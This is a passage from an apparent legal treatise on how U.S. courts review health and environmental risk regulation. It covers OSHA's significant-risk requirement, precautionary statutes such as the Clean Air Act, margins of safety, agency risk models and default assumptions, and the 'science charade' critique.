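A year later, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court decided the question about costs that the plurality had left open. The case concerned cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease called byssinosis. The industry's lawyer told the Court that the standard gave textile makers four years to reduce the dust to 0.2 milligrams per cubic meter of air in yarn manufacturing and 0.75 in weaving. He argued that OSHA had arrived at these limits by applying its carcinogen policy again.

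The Court upheld the standard five to three, with Powell not taking part. It held that the toxic-substances provision does not require OSHA to weigh costs against benefits. The Court reasoned that "feasible" means capable of being done, and that Congress had already put workers' health ahead of everything except whether the protection was achievable. Lower courts have since treated a footnote in the opinion as a majority's endorsement of the significant-risk requirement.

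OSHA must therefore show a significant risk before it can set an exposure limit. Once it has done so, it must reduce that risk as far as is feasible, even if the cost is out of proportion to the benefit. As a result, a small change in the estimated risk can decide whether an industry faces no new limit or the strictest one it can afford.

The finding must also concern the workers the standard covers. In *Texas Independent Ginners* (1980), the Fifth Circuit struck down a separate cotton-dust standard for gins, where workers separate cotton fiber from seed, because OSHA had relied on evidence about textile mills. Ginning is seasonal and exposes workers differently.

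After Benzene, OSHA began to publish numerical estimates of risk. In 1987 it issued a new benzene standard with the same 1 ppm limit the Court had rejected. It estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that exposure at 1 ppm would cause about 10. These estimates are far higher than the industry witness's, partly because OSHA assumed constant exposure at the stated level, while he used workers' actual exposures, which were often much lower.

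In its 1986 asbestos standard, OSHA reduced the limit from 2 fibers per cubic centimeter of air to 0.2. It estimated that this would cut cancer deaths over a working lifetime from 64 per 1,000 workers to 6.7. In 1994 it halved the limit to 0.1 and estimated the remaining risk at 3.4 per 1,000. Both remaining risks exceed one in a thousand because OSHA stopped at what it considered feasible. Stevens's one-in-a-thousand illustration concerns when the agency may act and does not guarantee workers that level of protection.

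### AFL-CIO v. OSHA: 428 limits in one rule

This method was slow. By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 standards for specific substances, and most of its other exposure limits dated from 1971. In 1989 it tried to catch up with a single rule setting limits for 428 substances, which lowered 212 existing limits and set first limits for 164 others. Industry groups challenged the rule as too strict, and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, challenged it as too weak. Both challenges succeeded in *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992), Judge Fay's opinion for the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

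The court did not object to OSHA regulating many substances at once, and it accepted the agency's view that effects such as severe coughing and eye irritation could count as material harm. But it held that each limit needed its own evidence that current exposures to that substance posed a significant risk and that the new limit would reduce it. OSHA had estimated that the rule as a whole would prevent 683 deaths and 55,000 illnesses a year, but that total did not show which limits would prevent them.

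Fay gave examples of entries with little supporting evidence. The limit for bismuth telluride appeared to rest on one animal study, which had found almost no effects at several times the permitted concentration. For aluminum welding fumes, OSHA cited no studies at all. It often set limits well below the levels at which anyone had observed harm, apparently by applying a safety factor, but it did not explain how it chose the factor. OSHA argued that scientists lacked mathematical models for most substances that do not cause cancer. The court answered that OSHA had managed to estimate the risks from lead and cotton dust.

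Other limits were too weak by OSHA's own account. The agency expected 3.7 extra deaths per 1,000 workers over a working lifetime at the new limit for carbon tetrachloride, and 40 at the new limit for vinyl bromide. It called both risks significant and did not claim that lower limits were infeasible, but said it had lacked the time and resources for closer analysis. The court held that administrative convenience did not excuse OSHA from either step, and it vacated the entire standard.

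The AFL-CIO's Margaret Seminario told the Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning was "not incorrect" but that the outcome was extreme. She wanted the unchallenged limits to stay in force while OSHA reconsidered the others. That would have been more proportionate, since a missing explanation does not show that a limit is unnecessary. Instead, OSHA went back to enforcing the earlier limits in March 1993 (NOAA, *Introduction to Occupational Health*).

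The decision does not rule out all broad rules. The Eleventh Circuit later upheld an OSHA respirator standard that applies across many workplaces. That standard regulates a method of protection, whereas in the 1989 rule OSHA made hundreds of separate claims about the danger of particular chemicals.

### How far the rule travels

The significant-risk requirement comes from an interpretation of a definition in one statute. It does not automatically bind agencies whose statutes are worded differently, such as a law that requires manufacturers to prove safety or one that allows action against harms that officials can reasonably anticipate. The D.C. Circuit had read the Clean Air Act's precautionary language broadly in *Ethyl* (1976), and Benzene did not overrule that reading. Where a statute refers to "unreasonable risk", courts have sometimes required agencies to weigh costs and benefits, which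 OSHA need not do under Cotton Dust.

Parts of the reasoning apply more widely. Lawyers can cite the observation that "safe" does not mean risk-free when interpreting any statute that contains the word. Stevens's reluctance to find vast power over industry in unclear language anticipated the major questions doctrine, and it would matter most for an agency claiming authority over a new technology. Courts have also applied the demand for specific explanations in other areas. In *Florida v. Becerra*, a dispute over federal restrictions on cruise ships during the Covid-19 pandemic, a court quoted the Eleventh Circuit (1992) in saying that "mere conclusory statements" are inadequate.

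The opinions offer less guidance when nobody can calculate a rate of harm. Stevens wanted the risk "quantified sufficiently" for OSHA to call it significant "in an understandable way", and Chief Justice Burger, who joined him, admitted that it was difficult to say precisely what this meant. In the 1992 case, Fay wrote both that OSHA must at least estimate the actual risk and that it must "quantify or explain" the risk to some reasonable degree. An agency without a number would rely on the second statement and on Powell's opinion. It would need evidence that the available methods could not produce a useful estimate, and expert testimony on how the harm would arise and why it would be serious.

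Stevens required OSHA to show that a significant risk was "more likely than not" to exist. The harm itself need not be likely, so OSHA can regulate a one-in-a-thousand danger, as in Stevens's example, even though each worker will probably escape it. But suppose experts think there is a 30 percent chance that a new chemical kills one worker in 100, and a 70 percent chance that it is harmless. The average risk is three in 1,000, which is higher than in Stevens's example, yet there is probably no risk. OSHA can act if a court accepts the average as the measure of risk, but not if the court asks whether the chemical is probably dangerous. Stevens did not say which approach he meant, and he did not need to with benzene, because nobody doubted that it could cause cancer at some dose.

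## Statutes that tell an agency to err on the side of safety

The Benzene plurality required OSHA to show that a significant risk more likely than not exists. Other agencies can sometimes act on less proof because Congress wrote their statutes to address threats of harm. These statutes reflect the precautionary principle, which holds that a regulator may act against a serious threat before scientists have settled whether it is real or how large it is. American statutes seldom use that term and instead use phrases such as "endanger" and "margin of safety". What an agency has to prove depends on which phrase Congress chose.

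### Leaded gasoline and the word "endanger"

Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in 1923 to raise its octane rating, and by the mid-1970s about 90 percent of American motor gasoline contained it. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let EPA control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 EPA ordered refiners to cut lead in stages over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Refiners and additive makers sued, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit set the rule aside. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule, five to four, in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

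Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in large amounts, but the effect of lead from gasoline was hard to show. People also took in lead from food, and some children ate flaking paint. Once lead is in the blood, nobody can tell where it came from. Lead in the air was so widespread that researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, and they could not ethically give people large doses. The companies argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, and that gasoline lead alone had to be the cause.

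Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, rejected both arguments. He reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town even if the town comes through unscathed. He also compared the provision with another section of the Act, under which EPA could list a pollutant for national air standards only if it "has an adverse effect" on health. He read those words as requiring proof of actual harm, and concluded that Congress meant something less by "endanger". He agreed with EPA that it meant "a significant risk of harm". He added that EPA's reading was owed deference in any case, but he had already found it correct, so the decision does not depend on the deference that *Loper Bright* ended. Wright also concluded that EPA could consider what gasoline added to total lead exposure, because an amount from the air and an amount from food might each be harmless alone but dangerous together.

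As a fallback, the Ethyl Corporation argued that the harm must at least be probable. Wright conceded that the dictionary supported this reading but held that danger combines probability and severity, so a "lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public as much as a greater risk of a lesser one. He wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation is inversely proportional to the harm. Taken literally, this means that if a 10 percent chance of poisoning 100 people is just enough, so is a 1 percent chance of poisoning 1,000. Under this approach, a 30 percent chance that a chemical is deadly could count as a danger even though the chemical is probably harmless.

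In a footnote, Wright said the formula must be applied within reasonable limits. He cited a case in which the court had let regulators give only minimal attention to the worst kind of reactor accident because it was so unlikely. He also doubted that a trivial harm, even if certain, would justify a national rule.

EPA had three kinds of evidence that people absorbed significant amounts of lead from the air. First, it calculated how much airborne lead would bring an average adult to 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, which it treated as a warning sign, although unequivocal poisoning starts at about 80. Second, it had population studies that found a consistent link between lead in air and lead in blood within individual cities, but not when comparing different cities. None of these studies controlled for diet. Third, it had two laboratory experiments that accounted for diet, and their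 results came close to the calculations. EPA also hypothesized that young children swallowed lead that had settled in dust.

The D.C. Circuit found that the evidence as a whole gave the rule a rational basis, and did not look for a single study that proved the case. EPA could not act on "hunches or wild guesses", but it could draw conclusions from trends, incomplete data and suspected relationships. Scientists normally set a stricter standard for themselves. Davis points out in *The "Shotgun Wedding" of Science and Law* that many toxicologists accept a finding only if there is no more than a 5 percent probability that it arose by chance. Wright said the court might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead, so the word "endanger" allowed but did not require EPA to act on this record.

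In 1977 Congress replaced "will endanger" and several similar phrases in the Act with a single test, whether pollution "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The House committee behind the change said it meant to endorse *Ethyl*. The new wording also replaced the "adverse effect" test for listing a pollutant, so EPA no longer had to prove actual harm to list one. EPA relied on the same phrase for its 2009 finding on greenhouse gases.

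### Asbestos in Lake Superior

Wright drew support from *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), in which the Eighth Circuit had weaker evidence. An iron-ore processor was discharging waste with asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth and other towns. Asbestos workers who inhaled such fibers developed cancer, but nobody had shown that swallowing them was dangerous. The theory that it might be was based on higher rates of stomach and bowel cancer among those workers. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, the Eighth Circuit called this an "acceptable but unproved" medical theory but still found that the discharge was "endangering" health under the federal water pollution statute.

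In the leaded gasoline dispute, everyone agreed that lead was poisonous but disagreed about how much was harmful. In *Reserve Mining*, the water might not have been dangerous at all. The case was a lawsuit to stop the pollution, so the judges had no agency rule to defer to and had to weigh the evidence themselves.

The courts took the weakness of the evidence into account when they considered the remedy. The trial judge had ordered the plant to close immediately. The Eighth Circuit instead gave the company a reasonable time to stop dumping in the lake, but required prompt action on the plant's air emissions, where the evidence of danger was stronger. EPA's lead rule was also gradual, and Wright mentioned this in its favor. When an agency's evidence is only suggestive, a court is probably more likely to uphold a phased limit than an immediate ban.

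### What a margin of safety adds

For the most common air pollutants, the Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national standards "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". The D.C. Circuit explained the second phrase in *Lead Industries Association v. EPA* (1980), after EPA had limited lead in outdoor air to 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter. EPA worked out the limit as follows:

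1. It wanted 99.5 percent of young children to have less than 30 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, which it calculated would require an average of 15.
2. It attributed 12 of those 15 micrograms to sources other than air, which left 3.
3. It estimated that each microgram of lead in a cubic meter of air adds about 2 micrograms to a deciliter of blood. Dividing 3 by 2 gives 1.5.

EPA chose 30 because lead starts to interfere with the formation of blood at around that level. The industry argued that this was a chemical change, not an illness, and that EPA could protect only against clearly harmful effects. The court rejected that argument, holding that Congress had provided the margin of safety because researchers might not yet have discovered every harm, or might disagree about whether an effect mattered. EPA could build in the margin through cautious choices at each step or add it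 at the end, but it could not consider cost or feasibility.

The full D.C. Circuit divided the task into two steps in a 1987 case about vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic that causes liver cancer. Another section of the Act covered such hazardous pollutants and required "an ample margin of safety". EPA had proposed in 1977 to lower its emission limit from 10 parts per million to 5, but withdrew the proposal in 1985 because it thought the cost was out of proportion to the benefit. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that a substance with no known safe level required a limit of zero.

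Judge Robert Bork rejected both positions. EPA first had to decide what level was safe, without considering cost. Citing Benzene, he said that "safe" does not mean free of risk, so that level did not have to be zero. Only then could EPA add the ample margin, and at that step it could consider cost and technical feasibility. In 1989 EPA put numbers on this approach in a rule on benzene emissions. It presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about one in 10,000 for the most exposed person was acceptable, then tried to bring the risk below one in a million for as many people as possible.

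The two decisions are hard to reconcile on wording alone, since EPA may consider cost when providing an "ample" margin of safety but not an "adequate" one, and "ample" sounds at least as protective. Bork reasoned that *Lead Industries* rested on the text and history of a different section. The Supreme Court confirmed the bar on considering cost for the national standards in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). EPA had tightened its limits on ozone and soot in 1997, and the D.C. Circuit had held that the agency had no principle for choosing one level above zero over another if the pollutants do some harm at any concentration.

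Justice Scalia answered that "requisite" means sufficient but not more than necessary, and that this gave EPA enough guidance for Congress to leave the decision to the agency without giving away its legislative power. He also held that Congress would not have hidden a power to weigh costs in such vague words. Justice Breyer agreed about costs, but wrote separately that the Act does not require EPA to eliminate every health risk, however slight, at any price.

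### The 2026 decision on soot

The most recent test of these rules is the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026). In December 2020, EPA kept its annual limit on fine particles, or soot, at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. Its outside scientific advisers were divided. EPA's Administrator was wary of relying on individual population studies and looked at the average of the pollution levels they reported, 13.5. In 2024, under President Biden, a new Administrator reduced the limit to 9. He put weight on newer studies and chose a figure just below 9.3, the lowest long-term average in the key American studies. By then the advisers agreed that 12 was too high. Most favored a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority preferred 10 to 11.

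Industry groups and states sued, and the court heard argument in December 2024. The second Trump administration then took over the defense, asked for several delays, and said it intended to write a replacement rule. In November 2025 it instead asked the court to cancel the limit. Mitchell Williams' *Clean Air Act US Court of Appeals Addresses EPA Motion for Vacatur* reports that EPA "confesses error" in the motion.

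On June 26, 2026, three judges unanimously refused the request and upheld the limit. EPA now argued that it could not revise a standard ahead of the Act's five-year schedule without a "thorough review", which it had not done. Judge Ginsburg pointed out that Congress had used the word "thorough" for the five-yearly review but left it out of the next sentence, which allows earlier revisions. EPA also argued that it should have considered costs, but its motion did not address *Whitman*. The challengers tried to avoid *Whitman* by distinguishing the decision to revise a standard from the choice of its level. Ginsburg held that considering costs in either decision would have the same forbidden effect.

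The court deferred to EPA on the science because the Act leaves the standard to the Administrator's "judgment". The challengers' best argument was that EPA's own analysis supported a limit closer to 10, since a standard up to 18 percent above the averages in the studies would generally keep exposures below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. The Administrator had answered that he wanted to protect people in the most polluted places. Ginsburg accepted this answer and added that the record could also support figures other than 9.

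Vargas (2026) notes in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* that if the court had granted the request, EPA could have dropped the limit without proposing a new rule or taking comments. EPA must now justify any change with reasons that can survive review under *State Farm*. But the law firm Bracewell (2026) observes that the ruling may also help the present EPA, which no longer needs a thorough review to revise a standard early.

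Business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court on August 28, 2026 to take the case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026). The states want the Court to decide whether EPA may consider cost when it chooses to revise a standard early. Jones's *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (2026) reports that the limit of 9 was still in place in mid-November.

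### A tenfold margin for children

Congress sometimes sets the safety margin itself. EPA may allow a pesticide residue on food only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". To set a human limit from animal tests, the agency has long divided the dose by ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 added a third factor of ten for infants and children, so the combined factor is normally 1,000. EPA may replace the third factor with a different margin only if "reliable data" show that it will be safe for them.

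This reverses the position in Benzene, where missing data counted against regulation. Here the strict figure applies unless EPA has evidence for relaxing it. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule in *Northwest Coalition v. EPA* (2008), where environmental groups challenged EPA's decisions to reduce the children's factor to three for four pesticides and drop it for three others.

The judges accepted EPA's computer estimates of pesticides in drinking water as reliable data. They also held that EPA could act before it received studies of effects on the developing nervous system, even though it had asked the manufacturers for them. But they sent three of the limits back because EPA had not adequately explained its choice of safety factor. EPA had said that tests showed no special sensitivity in the young, but not why this justified a factor of three, or none, rather than another number such as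 four or eight.

Judge Ikuta dissented on that point. She thought EPA had based the factors on well-established scientific practice, and that nobody had asked it to justify choosing three rather than four. She was probably right that EPA could have explained the number, because toxicologists often use three as half of a tenfold factor (three times three is roughly ten). Her procedural objection is less convincing, because the environmental groups had told EPA that it lacked reliable data for any reduction, and the statute required EPA to justify a reduction.

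The table compares the wording in these cases with the workplace safety law in Benzene.

| Statutory phrase | Finding required | Leading case |
|---|---|---|
| "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment" | A significant risk more likely than not exists | Benzene, Supreme Court, 1980 |
| "will endanger"; since 1977, "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" | A significant risk, judged by probability and severity together; the harm need not be probable | *Ethyl*, D.C. Circuit, 1976 |
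| "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety" | A level that is sufficient but no stricter than necessary, set without regard to cost | *Lead Industries*, D.C. Circuit, 1980; *Whitman*, Supreme Court, 2001 |
| "ample margin of safety" | A safe level set without regard to cost, then a further margin that may reflect cost | Vinyl chloride, D.C. Circuit, 1987 |
| Tenfold margin for children unless "reliable data" support another | To relax the margin, evidence that the new one is safe | *Northwest Coalition*, Ninth Circuit, 2008 |

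### Whether precaution has a stopping point

Critics say these laws have no natural limit. An agency that may act on suspicion could restrict almost anything, and if a pollutant has no safe level, the only fully cautious standard is zero. The American decisions partly answer this criticism. Wright ruled out guesses, Bork said that "safe" does not mean risk-free, and Scalia read "requisite" to mean strict enough but no stricter than necessary.

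European judges have addressed the objection more directly, because the European Union's treaties name the precautionary principle. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and make related human medicines ineffective. The EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, the only producer, sued, and the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002).

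The court held that a regulator may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. The regulator need not prove the risk, but the scientific data available at the time must adequately support it. The regulator also may not aim for zero risk, since nobody can prove that a product will never do harm. It may reject its scientific committee's advice only for reasons of comparable scientific quality. The theory in *Reserve Mining* would probably have met the requirement for scientific support, because it rested on cancers among workers.

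*Pfizer* addresses when a regulator may act, but gives less guidance on how far it should go. EPA, for example, set the soot limit just below the lowest average in its key studies. As the air gets cleaner, later studies will cover lower levels, and if they still find harm, the same method will lead to a lower limit. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* puts the national average at 7.6 micrograms after two decades of decline, and argues that the evidence becomes less certain as the limit falls. An Administrator can stop lowering the limit when he or she no longer finds the evidence convincing. But because cost is not a permitted reason, outsiders cannot easily tell whether an Administrator who cites weak evidence is really worried about expense.

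The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also objects that precaution against one danger can create another. If refiners replace lead with something worse, a cautious rule has made people less safe. Congress anticipated this in the 1970 provision on fuel additives, which required EPA to find, before banning an additive, that its likely substitute would endanger health less. Many precautionary statutes do not require such a finding, so a challenger would have to argue that the substitute is an important aspect of the problem, which *State Farm* requires the agency to consider.

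## Models, default assumptions and policy choices presented as science

In 1987, OSHA estimated the leukemia risk at 1 ppm of benzene by extrapolating from workers who had breathed far more, because it had no count of deaths at that level. Agencies produce many risk numbers for chemicals this way, and the results depend partly on assumptions that nobody can test. Challengers often attack those assumptions, which gives agencies a reason to describe them as science.

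### How an agency produces a risk number

The standard method for assessing risk comes from a 1983 report by the National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science. Regulators call the report the Red Book. *De-Risking Environmental Law* (Boyd 2024) lists the method's four steps. The agency identifies a hazard, works out how the harm varies with the dose, estimates how much of the substance people take in, and combines the results into a description of the risk.

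*The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (Wagner 1995) shows how science and policy alternate in a risk assessment. Suppose EPA wants to know what concentration of formaldehyde in drinking water would give one person in a million cancer. The best evidence usually comes from animals given high doses. Before anyone can analyze the results, EPA has to decide whether to count benign tumors or only malignant ones. It then needs a formula to predict what low doses do to animals, and an assumption about how much more sensitive people are, which regulators often set at 100 times. Researchers can measure how much water an adult drinks, but EPA must again choose a model for how much formaldehyde the body absorbs.

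No feasible experiment could replace the formula, since ruling out a risk above one in a million would take about six million animals. The Red Book lists dozens of questions that an agency has to settle without a scientific answer, and recommends that agencies state in writing why they chose each option.

Agencies settle the recurring questions with default assumptions. EPA's best-known default is that cancer risk is proportional to dose, down to zero. In 1994 another National Research Council committee explained why an agency might choose this linear model. The committee made two scientific judgments, that data and biological theory supported the model better than the alternatives for most carcinogens, and that it gave higher estimates than most other plausible models. It also relied on a policy judgment that an agency should pick a cautious model when nobody knows which one is right.

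In a hypothetical case, a high dose of a chemical gives tumors to an extra 20 percent of laboratory animals. People take in one-hundredth of that dose over their lives, and the agency assumes that people and animals react alike.

| Model | Calculation | Added risk | Extra cancers among 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: risk is proportional to dose | 0.20 × 1/100 | 2 in 1,000 | 200 |
| Quadratic: risk is proportional to the square of the dose | 0.20 × (1/100)² | 2 in 100,000 | 2 |
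| Threshold: small doses do nothing, and people's dose is below the threshold | None needed | None | 0 |

The linear estimate is twice the one-in-a-thousand risk in Justice Stevens's gasoline example, so OSHA could probably regulate if it used the linear model. The quadratic estimate is one-fiftieth of Stevens's figure, and under the threshold model there is nothing to regulate. Testing the low dose on 50 animals would not help choose between the models, because even if the linear model is right, about nine in ten such experiments would find no extra tumors.

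Real estimates can differ even more. Wagner reports that predictions for the same intake of the sweetener saccharin ranged from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancers per million, depending on the model. But the choice of model is not arbitrary. The Red Book points out that models that fit the data equally well may not be equally plausible biologically, and that research on how a chemical causes cancer can rule some of them out.

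### What courts ask of a model

In *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling*, McGarity and Wagner (2003) reviewed 30 years of court challenges to EPA's models. Judges generally accepted that models simplify reality and rely on imperfect data. EPA usually won if it disclosed its data and assumptions, answered its critics in detail and explained why the model suited the problem. It did not normally have to check the model against measurements before using it. When experts disagreed about the data, judges tended to side with the agency. In almost all the cases EPA lost, it had given a vague reply to a plausible, well-documented criticism.

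A challenger who shows only that an agency's model could be more accurate will probably lose. Evidence that the model fails in a particular case is much stronger, because the agency must then produce its own evidence that using the model still makes sense. In *Association of Battery Recyclers v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit reviewed EPA's use of a test that simulates what leaks out of waste in a municipal landfill. The court accepted the test for mining waste but rejected it for waste from old gas plants. EPA had witnesses who said that some mining waste had gone to such landfills, but it had no similar evidence about the gas-plant waste.

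Some courts have demanded more. In 1986 the Sixth Circuit refused to let EPA rely on a pollution model for two power plants on Lake Erie because the agency had not tested it at that site. McGarity and Wagner regard this ruling and the Fifth Circuit's rejection of a rat study in *Gulf South* as outliers. They conclude that such decisions give agencies little guidance on how to avoid similar rulings.

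The clearest example of a model that fit a chemical badly comes from the D.C. Circuit's decision on methylene diphenyl diisocyanate (MDI), which is used to make polyurethane foam. The Clean Air Act listed 189 hazardous air pollutants, and EPA had to decide which of them might pose a high risk in small quantities. Companies got less flexibility in how they cut emissions of the high-risk pollutants. EPA used one model for all 189, which assumed that a factory emitted ten tons a year as a gas, at 20°C, from a single stack ten meters high. For MDI, the model predicted a concentration near the factory about 100 times the level EPA considered safe, and the cutoff for the high-risk list was ten times the safe level.

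MDI is a solid at both 20°C and 37°C, and the manufacturers said that it typically spreads as fine particles. EPA replied that MDI was probably hotter than the surrounding air when it escaped, but cited no evidence. The manufacturers also submitted data showing that no plant emitted as much as ten tons a year. EPA had originally planned to list only pollutants that at least one plant emitted in that quantity, and had called this a "reality check". It dropped the check because small plants did not report their emissions.

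Ginsburg (1994), in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency*, held that EPA's listing of MDI was arbitrary because the agency had used a gas model that had no rational relationship to a chemical that does not behave like a gas. He added that a court will examine a model's fit more closely if the agency applies the model inflexibly. He accepted simplified and cautious models in general, and wrote that the usual test is whether their results are useful, not whether their assumptions are accurate. He let EPA treat emissions from all over a plant as if they came from one stack, because the manufacturers had not shown that MDI was unusual in this respect. EPA also lost because it based its safe level on nasal damage in rats, which was not among the serious effects it had said it would consider.

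Agencies may soon rely on models whose designers cannot explain a particular prediction. *Machine Rulemaking*, an unsigned student note in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, imagines the FDA using machine learning to predict, without knowing why, that drugs with a certain combination of features will harm children. The note concludes that disclosing how the agency designed, trained and tested such a model would probably satisfy arbitrary-and-capricious review, although the public might still not understand the decision. That seems right for an unchallenged prediction. But if a manufacturer had specific evidence that its own drug was different, good test results on other drugs might not be enough under *Chemical Manufacturers*.

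### Chloroform, and when a default must give way

EPA lost a different kind of case when it kept a default assumption that its own scientific findings had undermined. Chloroform forms when utilities disinfect water with chlorine. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to set a health goal for such contaminants at a level that causes no known or anticipated harm and leaves an adequate margin of safety. EPA then sets an enforceable limit as close to the goal as feasible. In 1994, EPA proposed a goal of zero for chloroform because it assumed that any dose could cause cancer.

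An expert panel later found that chloroform probably causes cancer by killing cells, which then regrow, rather than by acting on DNA. That meant low doses were unlikely to cause cancer. In March 1998 EPA agreed. It calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion based on cancer risk, which included a 1,000-fold margin, but proposed 300 to protect the liver. In December it returned to a goal of zero. It still described the science behind the threshold as "well founded", but wanted its Science Advisory Board to review the matter before it abandoned a long-held policy. The board could not finish before the legal deadline.

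In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit set aside the zero goal. The Act told EPA to use the "best available" science, and the court held that this meant the science available when the agency acted, even though later research might contradict it. EPA said it was also reconsidering how much of people's exposure came from water, which could lead to a goal of 70. The court replied that this uncertainty might justify choosing 70 but could not justify zero. It also rejected EPA's argument that the zero goal was harmless, because the goal could raise the cost of cleaning up contaminated land. EPA then removed the zero goal from its regulations.

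The manufacturers had not challenged the linear default itself. In 1992, the same court had upheld a goal of zero for perc, a dry-cleaning solvent, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *International Fabricare Inst. v. EPA*. Challengers can still lose when an agency has a duty to use the best available science. In 2003, the D.C. Circuit heard a similar objection to limits on radioactive substances in drinking water and accepted EPA's use of the latest federal radiation guidance, according to a letter from the U.S. Department of Justice.

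EPA lost the chloroform case because it had said publicly that the evidence against its default was good enough. If it had called the panel's findings promising but unsettled, it might have kept the zero goal for a few more years. The decision is correct under the statute's text, but it gives agencies a reason to be less candid about their own science.

### The science charade

Wagner argued in her 1995 article that agencies had many such reasons. She called the result the "science charade", in which an agency exaggerates what science contributed to a limit so that it does not have to answer for the policy choices behind it. Her argument has five steps:

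1. Science cannot answer every question that an agency must settle to set a limit on a toxic substance, so policy choices have to fill the gaps.
2. The gaps lie between questions that science can answer, and they look similar. Only people with scientific training can reliably tell them apart.
3. An agency that admits to a policy choice invites opposition from politicians, interest groups and the public.
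4. The admission also makes the agency more likely to lose in court, because judges defer to scientific judgments and many statutes tell agencies to base their limits on science.
5. An agency can therefore protect itself by presenting the whole limit as a scientific result, and few outsiders will notice.

She did not think this was always deliberate. Officials who don't understand the gaps may hand the job to scientists. Some scientists then keep looking for answers that do not exist, which delays the rule. Others fill the gaps with their own values.

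One of Wagner's main examples is the 1978 limit on lead in air, which EPA calculated from a safe blood level of 30 micrograms per deciliter. She says levels up to 38 were equally plausible, and that EPA justified its choice only with phrases such as "prudent health policy". The political scientist Shep Melnick, whose study she cites, concluded that 30 appealed to officials partly because it was a round number, 25 percent below the previously recognized threshold. He thought EPA chose its two-to-one ratio of blood lead to air lead for much the same reason. EPA admitted that the share of lead it attributed to air was a policy choice, but did not say what it based that choice on.

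Wagner also blames the charade for slow regulation. By her count, agencies had issued fewer than 15 percent of the necessary standards under science-based laws by 1987. Where Congress let them base limits on available technology, they produced about three times as many in the same period.

The lead example shows that EPA explained its choices badly, but not that fear of judges was the cause. The slow pace had other explanations, including that OSHA had to make a separate finding of significant risk for each substance. The later review by McGarity and Wagner provides better support for the fourth step. They found that challenges to an agency's data rarely succeeded, while a "surprising number" of courts second-guessed the policy assumptions in risk models. But they also found that agencies did best when they explained their assumptions fully. Hiding a choice therefore carries its own legal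 risk, especially if a commenter has noticed it.

James Conrad, a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, argued in *The Reverse Science Charade* (Conrad, 2003) that agencies also do the opposite, overstating the limits of science to keep their defaults. The council's members benefit when agencies drop cautious defaults, but the chloroform case fits his description well. An agency might also do both, exaggerating the uncertainty about one assumption and concealing it about another.

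Wagner later gave agencies more credit. *A Place for Agency Expertise* (Wagner, 2015) describes how they had begun to ask for several rounds of comments on their science-policy choices, send their work to outside experts and invite dissent. She remained critical of the courts, arguing in *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy* (Wagner, 2025) that hard look review makes agencies concentrate on disputed facts when they should be building trustworthy processes.

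Boyd goes further and criticizes quantified risk assessment itself. He argues that it has mainly constrained agencies, because opponents can turn any political dispute into an endless one about models and technique. When he wrote, EPA had been reassessing the cancer risk from dioxin for more than 30 years and had produced estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, warned that EPA's database of risk assessments was in danger of becoming obsolete. Boyd wants regulators to accept that uncertainty will remain and to start from their legal duty to protect public health.

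The delays are real, but many agencies lack the authority to follow his advice. OSHA lost its 428 exposure limits partly because it had not estimated the risk from each substance separately. An agency has more freedom under a precautionary statute, but without some estimate of the risk, neither the public nor a judge can easily tell a serious danger from a trivial one.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

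Aaron Nielson, a law professor writing for the Civitas Institute, warns that agencies may be more tempted to present their policies as science now that courts no longer give them *Chevron* deference on questions of law. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Professor Aaron Nielson on the Dangers of a Post-Chevron "Science Charade"* (2026) notes that he concedes hard look review may limit this. Scoville (2022) is more worried about presidents, and argues that White House control combined with very deferential review lets agencies disguise political decisions as scientific ones.

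Courts can reject a stated reason that officials invented, but the leading case did not concern science. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Census Bureau had advised him that the question would discourage some households from responding and that existing government records would provide better data.

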